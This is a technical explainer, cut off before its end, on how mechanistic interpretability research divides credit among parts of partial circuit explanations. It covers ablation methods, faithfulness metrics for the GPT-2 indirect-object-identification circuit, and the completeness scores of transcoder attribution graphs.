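# Dividing credit among the parts of a partial mechanistic explanation of a neural network

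## Partial explanations and the two questions of credit

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. The procedure a network follows comes from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, so researchers must work out by experiment what those numbers do. They usually produce a *partial explanation*, which describes some of the parts behind a behaviour and leaves others undescribed.

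A partial explanation can still predict most of what the network does. We can then ask two questions about credit, which are easy to confuse. The first is how much of the behaviour each named part produces. The second is how much more we should now believe each claim in the explanation.

### Components and the residual stream

Most published cases concern *transformers*, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the *logit*. A higher logit means the model gives that token a higher probability of coming next. The *residual stream*, a list of numbers for each token position, connects the input to the output. It starts as an encoding of the token at that position, its *embedding*, and each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in. At any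 depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

The layers contain attention heads and MLP blocks. An *attention head* moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each position up to the current one, takes a weighted sum of what the stream holds at those positions, and adds a transformed version of that sum at the current position. A head "attends to" a word when the weight on that word's position is large. An *MLP block* transforms what the stream holds at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used often in this literature, has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP block.

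A *component* is any part of a network that an experimenter can intervene on by itself. It can be an attention head, an MLP block, a single neuron inside a block, or a feature that researchers extract with a second, fitted model. The size of the problem depends greatly on which kind of component is used. The models that Li and Subramani (2026) examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* had between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

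The effects of components need not add up, even though their outputs are summed in the residual stream. A late head takes its input from the sum of everything earlier, so removing an early head also changes what the late one computes. This interaction causes much of the difficulty in dividing credit.

### Ablation and the logit difference

The basic experiment is *ablation*, in which the experimenter replaces a component's output with a *reference value* that carries no information about the current input, then lets the rest of the network run. Three choices of reference value are common, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines them exactly. Zero ablation uses 0 at each position. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another, independently drawn input.

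Suppose one number in an attention head's output is 7 on the sentence being studied, 5 on average and 2 on another sentence. Zero ablation changes it by 7, mean ablation by 2 and resampling from the other sentence by 5. These are three different experiments, so we have no reason to expect the same result from each.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) argues that replacing a component's output with zero is arbitrary. Later components may rely on the average output as a constant, and removing that constant can do damage unrelated to the information under study. Using the average instead keeps whatever stays the same across the reference inputs and removes what varies, so the experimenter must choose those inputs carefully. The same is true of resampling, which often uses a text altered just enough to change the right answer, as *Rethinking Circuit Completeness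 in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes.

Experimenters usually measure an ablation's effect on the behaviour by the change in the *logit difference*, which is the model's logit for the correct answer minus its logit for a chosen wrong answer. When the difference is zero, the model gives both answers the same probability. Each added unit multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 2.7.

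A *circuit* is a set of components and their connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. The two standard requirements for a circuit are necessity and sufficiency. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a component necessary if the behaviour disappears when the experimenter removes it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active.

### The indirect object identification circuit

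Everything that follows uses one historical case, the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for *indirect object identification* (IOI). IOI is still used as a test task in 2026, though the model is tiny by current standards. The task is to supply the next word of a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the logit difference compares it with the wrong answer "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the full model had a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and preferred the indirect object 99.3% of the time.

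A simple algorithm solves the task:

1. Identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs twice.
3. Output the name that remains.

Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads, in seven classes, do this. The label 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | What the heads do, according to the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a token to the position after it |
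| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write down its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, through the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
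| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to the same name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Copy the name when the name movers are out of action |

Their ablations show how to choose a reference value carefully. They replaced a head's output with its average over sentences that used the same template but contained three unrelated names. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so averaging over those sentences instead would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice, which is half the solution.

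The evidence for the claims in the right-hand column varies in strength. Wang and colleagues tested whether each name mover head copies names in general. If the head attended fully to a name, that name would be among the five highest logits in more than 95% of trials, compared with fewer than 20% for an average head. They write that they lacked time for some checks they wanted to run on the duplicate token and induction heads. Head 0.10, which they class as a duplicate token head, did not behave like one on random sequences of tokens. Even so, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when they mean-ablated the other heads, and that one figure supports the explanation as a whole.

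### A toy network

Real circuits are too complex for us to check a definition by hand, so we will use a toy network with four components, A, B, C and D, alongside the IOI circuit. Its score corresponds to the logit difference. The score starts at 0, gains 12 if C and at least one of A and B are on, and gains 3 if D is on. A component is on when it runs normally and off when the experimenter has ablated it. We can think of A and B as each computing the same intermediate result, C as turning that result into an answer, and D as making a small contribution on its own.

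| On | Off | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | none | 15 |
| B, C, D | A | 15 |
| A, C, D | B | 15 |
| A, B, D | C | 3 |
| A, B, C | D | 12 |
| A, C | B, D | 12 |
| B, C | A, D | 12 |
| C, D | A, B | 3 |
| A, B | C, D | 0 |
| C | A, B, D | 0 |
| D | A, B, C | 3 |
| none | A, B, C, D | 0 |

Four subsets are missing from the table: A alone and B alone score 0, and each scores 3 together with D.

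The toy network has one of each of the three gates that Chen and colleagues use to analyse circuits: an OR gate, where any one input is enough; an AND gate, where every input is needed; and an ADDER, where inputs contribute separately. The network is cleaner than any real model, in which components are rarely exactly interchangeable and ablation seldom leaves the output completely unchanged.

### Causal credit and evidential credit

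*Causal credit* is the share of a behaviour that a measure assigns to a component, such as an attention head. *Evidential credit* is the increase in a researcher's *credence* (her degree of belief, as a probability) in one claim within an explanation after a successful test. If her credence rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the claim receives 0.2 in evidential credit. A component can have high causal credit while a claim about it has little evidential credit, and the reverse is also possible.

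When Wang and colleagues ablated the MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time in 2022, most made little difference to the IOI task, but ablating the first-layer block reversed the sign of the logit difference. The model now preferred the wrong name on average, so the ablation reduced the logit difference by more than its original value. Despite this very large effect, the block is not in the table of classes, because Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLP blocks to future work.

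*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later proposed that the block's output is the model's "effective embedding", a reworked encoding of the input token that later components use in place of the original. Part of the evidence is that deleting the original embedding from the stream just after this block slightly improves the model's predictions of ordinary text. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) likewise describes the block as an extended embedding. This work made it reasonable to believe more about the block's role, although the block's effect on the IOI task had not changed.

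A large effect is a rather poor guide to a component's role in a task, because the component may matter to everything the model does. Li and Subramani extracted circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more harm than ablating a random set of similar components, so the circuits were causally important. But ablating the circuit for a different task did nearly as much harm. The gap averaged 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another.

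The opposite case is head 10.7, which the IOI table lists as a negative name mover. McDougall and colleagues studied it on ordinary web text and concluded that its main role is copy suppression. When earlier layers already favour a word that has appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit. To test this, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, measured how much the model's output probabilities changed, and compared that with the change from mean-ablating the head's direct effect on the output. By this measure, copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. The figure falls to 45% if the comparison uses absolute changes in *loss*, the penalty for giving the actual next word a low probability. Even so, few components of any language model have a role supported by this much evidence.

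The head still has only a slight effect on ordinary text. In McDougall and colleagues' plot of ablations along different paths from the head, the model's average loss stays between 3.03 and 3.044. (A footnote in the same paper gives a higher figure for the direct effect, above 0.05.) The head matters much more on the IOI task. With the other negative name mover already removed from the circuit, removing head 10.7 raised the logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07. Causal credit is therefore always for a particular behaviour, and the same head with the same role can have little of it on one set of texts and much on another.

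Several recent papers ask researchers to distinguish the two kinds of credit. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns against assigning a head a role just because ablating it does harm and restoring it undoes the harm. A claim about the role needs an intervention matched to that role. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that a component can matter because it supports fluent text in general, regardless of the variable the researcher had in mind. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) assesses the evidence for each claim in its setting rather than giving a whole paper one grade.

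### Why a partial success leaves both questions open

A test of a circuit tests many parts at once. Suppose an investigator of the toy network has found A and C but does not know about B and D. She ablates everything except A and C and gets a score of 12 out of a possible 15, a good result. A or C alone scores 0, so the 12 depends on both, and she cannot tell from that score how to divide the credit between them.

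The investigator could also have left the unnamed parts running and ablated the parts she had named. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists this choice, between ablating the circuit and ablating its complement, as one of six that an experimenter has to make. With B and D running, ablating A leaves the score at 15, while ablating C lowers it to 3. A was indispensable when B and D were ablated, but it is not indispensable here. The difference is due to B, so an investigator who knows only A and C cannot explain it.

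Published results show the same sensitivity. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) counted single neurons and single channels of attention heads in a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. Removing thirteen of these components while the others ran destroyed a prediction, but eight were enough to produce it when all the others at that position were set to zero. In the IOI experiments, Wang and colleagues treated the unnamed parts in both ways. They mean-ablated the heads outside the circuit but left every MLP block running, including the one whose removal reverses the answer. Some of the 87% therefore depends on components that the explanation does not describe.

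The evidential question also stays open because the investigator's score of 12 depends only on which components are on, not on what she believes they do. If she has described A as a detector of repeated names and it is really something else, the score is still 12. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where explanation and model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. A score for the whole circuit is evidence about behavioural faithfulness. The claims in the right-hand column of the IOI table concern explanatory faithfulness, and most of the evidence for them has to come from other experiments, such as the copying test for the name movers.

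## The share of a behaviour that a circuit reproduces

Researchers usually test a whole circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. *Faithfulness* measures how close the result comes to the full model. Its calculation uses up to three scores, usually logit differences, each averaged over many inputs: F(M) for the full model, F(C) for the circuit, and F(∅) for the model with every component ablated.

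### Two formulas

The simpler formula is a plain ratio:

faithfulness = F(C) / F(M)

The toy circuit of A and C has a faithfulness of 12/15, or 80%. The missing 20% is D's contribution. Leaving out B does not lower faithfulness while A is on, so the measure does not show that B exists.

The plain ratio assumes that a circuit with a score of 0 has achieved nothing. This is true of the toy network, where F(∅) is 0, but a real model may still favour one answer after the experimenter has ablated every component under study. The second formula subtracts this leftover preference from both terms:

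faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

The denominator is now the part of the score that depends on the components, and the numerator is how much of that part the circuit recovers. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) prefer this version in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, because a value of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model and a value of 1 means it matches the full model.

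Suppose the toy network's score started at 5 or at −5 instead of 0:

| Starting score, F(∅) | Full network | A and C only | Plain ratio | Ratio after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 12 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 20 | 17 | 85% | 80% |
| −5 | 10 | 7 | 70% | 80% |

A and C have the same effect in every row, but only the second formula gives them the same score. With a starting score of 5, the plain ratio would give 25% to a circuit with no components. Two recent papers, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) and *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), both subtract the starting score. The second paper calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the difference, a threshold that A and C would miss.

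F(∅) also depends on the reference value. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, by Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders, gives an example from a model that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it was right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When they resampled instead, it was never right. Resampling replaces information about the current input with information about another. Here the other input was a sentence about an athlete in a different sport, so the replacement values pushed the model towards that sport.

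### What went into the 87%

For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues reported the gap between the full model's score, F(M), and the circuit's score, F(C), without subtracting F(∅). The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit reproduces 87% of the score by this measure. The odds on the right name are about 35 to 1 in the full model and about 22 to 1 in the circuit.

Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit again while varying the method. They describe an ablation by six choices:

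| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads and MLP blocks, single neurons, features | Heads |
| Type of component | Nodes, edges or whole paths through the network | Nodes |
| Reference value | Zero, mean, resampled, random noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those where the explanation gives a component no role | Only those with no role |
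| Direction | Ablate on the normal input, or restore normal values on an altered input | Ablate |
| Set | The circuit or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

A *node* here is a component, such as a head, and an *edge* is the connection from one component to a later one. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one later component receives. Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

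Depending on these choices, scores for the IOI circuit ranged from below 0% to above 100%. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores.

A score below 0% means that the circuit prefers the wrong name. A score above 100% is possible when a circuit leaves out components that work against the answer. Suppose we add to the toy network a component E that lowers the score by 4 whenever it is on. The full network now scores 11, and A and C together still score 12, so the plain ratio is 109%. The negative name movers in the IOI circuit also work against the answer.

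The percentage also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences and then divided. Miller and colleagues also tried dividing for each sentence and then averaging the percentages, which gave substantially higher figures. In a made-up example with two sentences, the full model scores 6 and the circuit 4 on the first, while the full model scores 0.5 and the circuit 1 on the second. Averaging first gives 77% (5 divided by 6.5), whereas averaging the separate percentages, 67% and 200%, gives 133%. The second sentence contributes little to the totals but dominates the average of percentages, because the full model barely prefers one name over the other and the divisor is therefore small.

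Miller and colleagues found more extreme cases among real sentences, including a few with percentages in the tens of thousands. Small denominators would explain these, but even the middle half of the sentences covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. Sentences that name the subject first scored consistently higher than those that name the indirect object first. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but overshoots or undershoots it on many individual sentences.

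### A model whose correct circuit is known

Miller and colleagues examined whether some of these methods are worse at finding the true circuit. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a written program, so its algorithm was known in advance. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x. For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

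The model has an edge from the input directly to an attention head in the second layer. The head uses this edge only to get the position of each character in the sequence. Positions are the same whatever the characters are, so resampling from another sequence replaces this information with an identical copy. The output does not change, so by this test the edge does not belong in the circuit, but it does by zero ablation, which destroys the information.

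Earlier researchers graded three automatic circuit-finding methods against the zero-ablation circuit, which they took to be the correct one. All three methods relied on resampling, and none fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the resampling circuit instead, all three recovered it perfectly. The earlier scores were lower because the reference circuit was based on a different kind of ablation from the one the methods used.

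Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task. The zero-ablation circuit is correct if the task includes working out positions, and the resampling circuit is correct if positions are given. For IOI, they similarly argue that zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who takes that for granted and wants to explain which name it outputs. Mueller and colleagues agree that the altered input largely defines the task. They point out that if the altered input replaces one name with a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one.

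### Which choices are conventions

This conclusion holds for the reference value, but several of the six choices are right or wrong once a researcher has stated what she claims about a circuit.

Miller and colleagues argue that a test should ablate connections if the explanation specifies connections, and should respect token positions if it specifies those. The IOI explanation specifies both, so the test that fits it best ablates edges at specific positions. The median score on that test was well over 100%, while the 87% comes from a coarser test.

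The claim being tested also determines the direction of the intervention and the set of components to intervene on. To show that a circuit is sufficient, an experimenter should run the normal input and ablate everything outside the circuit, so that information about the input can reach the output only through the circuit. Restoring the circuit's normal values in a run on an altered input instead lets that information pass from the circuit to the output through connections that the circuit does not include. To show that the circuit is necessary, the experimenter should ablate the circuit.

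A larger reference sample is better, so its size isn't a convention either. A mean ablation is supposed to insert the average over a whole distribution, and the sample Wang and colleagues used, only about seven sentences per template, estimates that average poorly. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness rose steadily as they averaged over more sentences.

Averaging the circuit's and the model's preferences across sentences, then dividing the circuit's average by the model's, measures how much of the model's average preference the circuit reproduces. Averaging the percentages for individual sentences is hard to defend for any purpose, because a few sentences on which the model is nearly indifferent can determine the result. A researcher who claims that the circuit works sentence by sentence should report the spread of those percentages.

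The remaining choices are the reference value, which determines the question being asked, and cut-offs such as 85%, which are pure convention. It is sensible to report results for several reference values. Li and Subramani used zero ablation in their main experiments, then repeated them with averages over altered inputs. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) keeps its sets of heads fixed and measures how their effects change between removal and two directions of patching, rather than assuming that one circuit is correct under every replacement.

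### Parts that help and parts that matter

Whether an overshoot such as 109% is better or worse than a score of 100% depends on what the circuit is for. Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers had been using faithfulness for two different goals. Some wanted the components that help a model do a task, while others wanted every component with a measurable influence, including those that do harm. In the toy network with E added, the circuit for the first goal consists of A, C and D, and it scores 15 out of 11, or 136%. Including E, as the second goal requires, brings the score to exactly 100%.

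The benchmark has a separate measure for each goal. A method for finding circuits must propose circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and the benchmark plots their faithfulness against size. The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under this curve, so faithfulness above 1 raises it. The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, so faithfulness either above or below 1 raises it. A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0.

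On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. The best method on both measures was to ablate each edge separately and rank the edges by effect. Choosing the edges that helped most gave a CPR of 2.30, which means the circuits averaged more than twice the full model's logit difference. Choosing the edges with the largest effects of either sign gave a CMD of 0.02. Each result is excellent on its own measure, but the circuits with a CPR of 2.30 would describe the model poorly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CMD for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour, including unwanted behaviour.

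CPR and CMD can rank methods differently. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with a rival on twelve combinations of model and task from the benchmark. The rival had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot. But the sum of 1 − CMD over the twelve combinations was 9.1 for their method and 1.0 for the rival, where a perfect total is 12.

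They also object that both measures give the range from 50% to 51% of the model as much weight as the range from 1% to 2%, although nearly any method does well with half the model. In one example, the first method recovers the behaviour with very small circuits, while the second recovers nothing until it has about 1% of the components and then overshoots. The second method scores better on both CPR and CMD, but the first scores better, by 0.76 to 0.59, on a measure that gives small circuits more weight and caps the score at 1.

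### Right answers and wrong answers

All these measures average over inputs, and on most tasks studied, the model is usually right. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether circuits also reproduce a model's mistakes by giving the same wrong answers. They gave each input a fixed list of possible answers and took the one with the highest logit as the model's choice. They separated the inputs the model got right from those it got wrong, and counted how often the circuit matched the model's choice in each group.

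They ran this test on IOI in GPT-2 small, on completing code documentation in a four-layer model, and on school science questions and subtraction in three larger models (0.5 to 8 billion parameters). For IOI they used 100,000 sentences, of which GPT-2 small got 884 wrong. The table gives their results for the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified. "Learned constants" are fixed values that they trained to keep the circuit's output as close as possible to the full model's.

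| Reference value | Faithfulness | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 95.6% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resampled | 64.4% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Learned constants | 90.6% | about 100% | 10.0% |

The score of 95.6% is higher than the original 87%, although both are for the same heads and use the same kind of reference value. Zhang and colleagues subtracted F(∅). They also averaged over 128 reference sentences per template instead of about seven, which should raise the score, based on Miller and colleagues' finding.

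The last column is more surprising, because the circuit reproduces only 15.2% of the model's mistakes under mean ablation, while a coin toss between the two possible names would reproduce half. The circuit answers the other 84.8% correctly. This barely affects faithfulness, because the mistakes make up less than 1% of the sentences. The circuit reproduces the most mistakes with the reference value that gives the lowest faithfulness, though it also fails to reproduce some right answers. Three circuits from automatic methods did little better under mean ablation. These three and the 26 heads matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's right answers and 11.4% to 41.7% of its mistakes.

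Circuits may reproduce fewer mistakes than right answers because models tend to make mistakes by small margins, which any small disturbance could reverse. Zhang and colleagues checked this by pairing each mistake with a right answer that the model had preferred by a similar margin. The results on the science questions partly support this explanation. For one circuit in the largest model, agreement on right answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7% after pairing, below the 54.9% for mistakes. On IOI, small margins don't explain the gap, because the 26 heads still matched 94.9% of the paired right answers and 14.8% of the mistakes. One circuit for the documentation task, however, reproduced more of the mistakes (69.4%) than of the right answers (65.6%) under mean ablation.

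They also searched for what the IOI circuit was missing and added heads at 63 more combinations of head and position. On 26,000 new sentences, the larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of the mistakes, up from 14.2%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Similar random additions reached 41.3% at most, so size alone does not explain the gain. Part of the missing influence came from the object in the sentence, which has no role in the three-step algorithm for IOI. When they replaced what the added heads read from the object with what those heads would have read from the word "snack", the circuit switched to the right name in 107 of the 137 mistakes that it had newly reproduced.

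How much this counts against the original circuit depends on what the circuit is claimed to explain. It only slightly weakens the circuit as an explanation of how GPT-2 small finds the right name, but if the claim is about what the model does with IOI sentences, the circuit is wrong about most of the cases that someone investigating a failure would care about.

### What the 87% licenses

If we mean-ablate every attention head outside the 26-head circuit, as Wang and colleagues did, and leave the MLP blocks running, GPT-2 small keeps on average 87% of its preference for the right name. This figure applies only to the 26 heads together under that one intervention. As Vaidyanathan and colleagues note, we cannot tell from a single number for a set which members produce the effect or how they depend on one another.

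We also can't divide the score equally among the heads, because each would get about 3.3%, including the negative name movers, which lower the score. In the toy network, an equal division would give B a share of the credit even though adding it to the circuit of A and C leaves the faithfulness at 80%.

Wang and colleagues' results show the same thing in a real model. They also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup name movers, the negative name movers and a few other heads. Its gap from the full model was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the circuit of all 26 heads. They still preferred the larger circuit because it did better on some tests of completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to keep behaving alike when the same components are removed from both. Measured by faithfulness alone, the other 13 heads made the circuit worse, so a head in a circuit that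 scores 87% does not necessarily account for a positive share of that score.

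## What the explanation leaves unnamed

The explanation of the IOI circuit doesn't describe the MLP blocks, and the 87% figure doesn't estimate what they contributed. Researchers can better measure what is missing from explanations built from learned features. At each layer, they can calculate how much of the network's actual output the features fail to reproduce, then trace how much that missing part affects the answer. The missing part belongs to the *remainder*, which is whatever takes part in a behaviour without appearing in the explanation.

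### Features and error terms

A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. One likely reason is *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second model, trained with the aim of separating these concepts. It converts the numbers a layer computes into a much longer list, nearly all zeros, and rebuilds the original numbers from that list. Each entry in the list is a *feature*, which researchers usually label by reading the texts that activate it.

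A *transcoder* also uses a sparse list of features, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, so it can stand in for the block. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature at one layer can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's block and every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

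Here a(k) lists the activations of the features at layer k, and the matrix W(k→ℓ) turns them into a contribution to layer ℓ. The *error term* is the block's true output minus this prediction:

e(ℓ) = y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ)

If one number in the true output is 7 and the features predict 5, the error there is 2. Every input has its own error terms, one for each layer and token position. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active on a typical token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used 30 million features, about 235 of them active, and the error was 21.7%.

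### Building an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* shows how active features lead from one particular prompt to one particular output. Ameisen and colleagues build it in four steps:

1. They replace every MLP block with the transcoder's prediction and leave the attention heads running. This is the *replacement model*.
2. They choose a prompt and add its error terms back in. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weight each head puts on each position) and the factors that rescale the residual stream, using the values from the original model's run. This *local replacement model* gives exactly the original output on that prompt.
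3. They draw a node for each input token, each active feature and each likely output token, plus an *error node* for each layer and token position.
4. They compute the direct effect of each node on each later node, which becomes the edge between them.

The edge from a feature s to a feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is how much the input to t changes for each unit of that activation. An activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 give an edge of 2. Because the frozen model is linear between features, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input. Error nodes have edges going out but none coming in.

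In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for that word and features that promote its first letter, to features that promote "DAG". A companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to nine behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### The two scores

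Both scores for a graph measure how much influence passes through features rather than error nodes. To calculate them, Ameisen and colleagues drop the signs of the edges and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the influence of one node on another is the total strength of all paths between them. If A now stands for the matrix of rescaled edges, the matrix of influences is

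B = A + A² + A³ + …

Any path traced back from the output ends at either an input token or an error node, so the influences of these two groups on the output sum to 1. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write the *replacement score* as the input tokens' part of that total:

replacement score = Σ B(output, e), summed over the input tokens e

This is the share of influence on the output that we can trace all the way back to the prompt through features alone. The *graph completeness score* instead looks one step back from each node:

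graph completeness score = Σ I(v) × (1 − E(v)) / Σ I(v)

The sums run over the features and the output. I(v) is the influence of node v on the output, with the output's influence on itself set to 1, and E(v) is the share of v's direct input that comes from error nodes. Despite its name, this score is unrelated to the completeness tests that Wang and colleagues ran on the IOI circuit.

Suppose a prompt activates one feature, which activates a second, which produces the output, and each of these three nodes gets 20% of its input from an error node. The graph completeness score is 0.8. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, because the share of influence that traces back to the prompt falls by 20% at each of the three steps.

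Published values vary with the model and the transcoder. The table includes approximate figures from *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders.

| Source | Model | Transcoder | Replacement score | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, one prompt | 18-layer research model | Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, same prompt | 18-layer research model | One per layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |
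| Zhuo and colleagues, mean of 100 prompts | Qwen3-8B | Cross-layer, four training methods | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.89 to 0.90 |
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | Cross-layer | About 0.8 | About 0.95 |

The first two rows have nearly the same completeness but very different replacement scores. This suggests that the errors at each step are about equally large, and that the cross-layer graph scores higher mainly because its paths have fewer steps. On another prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph.

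A graph with fewer steps is easier to read but may misdescribe the model. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, the per-layer graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into features at the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues note that if the Copenhagen and Denmark features in the original model reinforce each other from layer to layer, the cross-layer graph does not show this. The cross-layer graph's higher score would then come partly from describing the mechanism less accurately.

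### What the scores cannot show

The most serious gap is in attention. The graph shows what information a head moved from one position to another, but not why the head attended where it did, because its attention pattern is frozen. No error node marks this omission, and both scores could be perfect despite it.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show the interesting part of the mechanism, which is that a head attended there because the word before it was "Aunt". When the model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list of options, but not to the fact that option B was 1945.

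With attention frozen, a graph of the IOI circuit would omit the circuit's central step in the same way. It could trace the answer "Mary" back to "Mary" in the sentence without showing how the S-inhibition heads had shifted the name movers' attention to that name.

One response is to change the model so that its attention is easier to follow. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) does this by training GPT-2 and OLMo-7B further with a penalty on attention connections between tokens. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections, and its loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo kept 0.44%, and its loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. In an ordinary model, dozens of attention components can affect a single edge of an attribution graph. In the retrained models few do, so researchers can identify the heads responsible. However, this explains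 the retrained model, and the original may do the same task differently.

The scores also depend on the local replacement model having the same mechanism as the original. An exact match on one prompt does not establish this. Ameisen and colleagues tested it by ablating features in the original model across 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. When they changed features in both models, the effects one layer later were reasonably similar, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

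A graph of active features also omits inactive ones, even when their suppression helps explain the model's output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress features that would otherwise lead the model to refuse to answer. Finally, these scores, like circuit faithfulness, do not measure whether the labels are correct.

### Three policies for the remainder

The first policy is to keep the error terms in the calculation as constants, as the local replacement model does. The model's output then matches the original network's by construction, so the match is not evidence for the features. The constants also become wrong as soon as an experimenter changes an earlier feature, because the error terms would change too in the real network.

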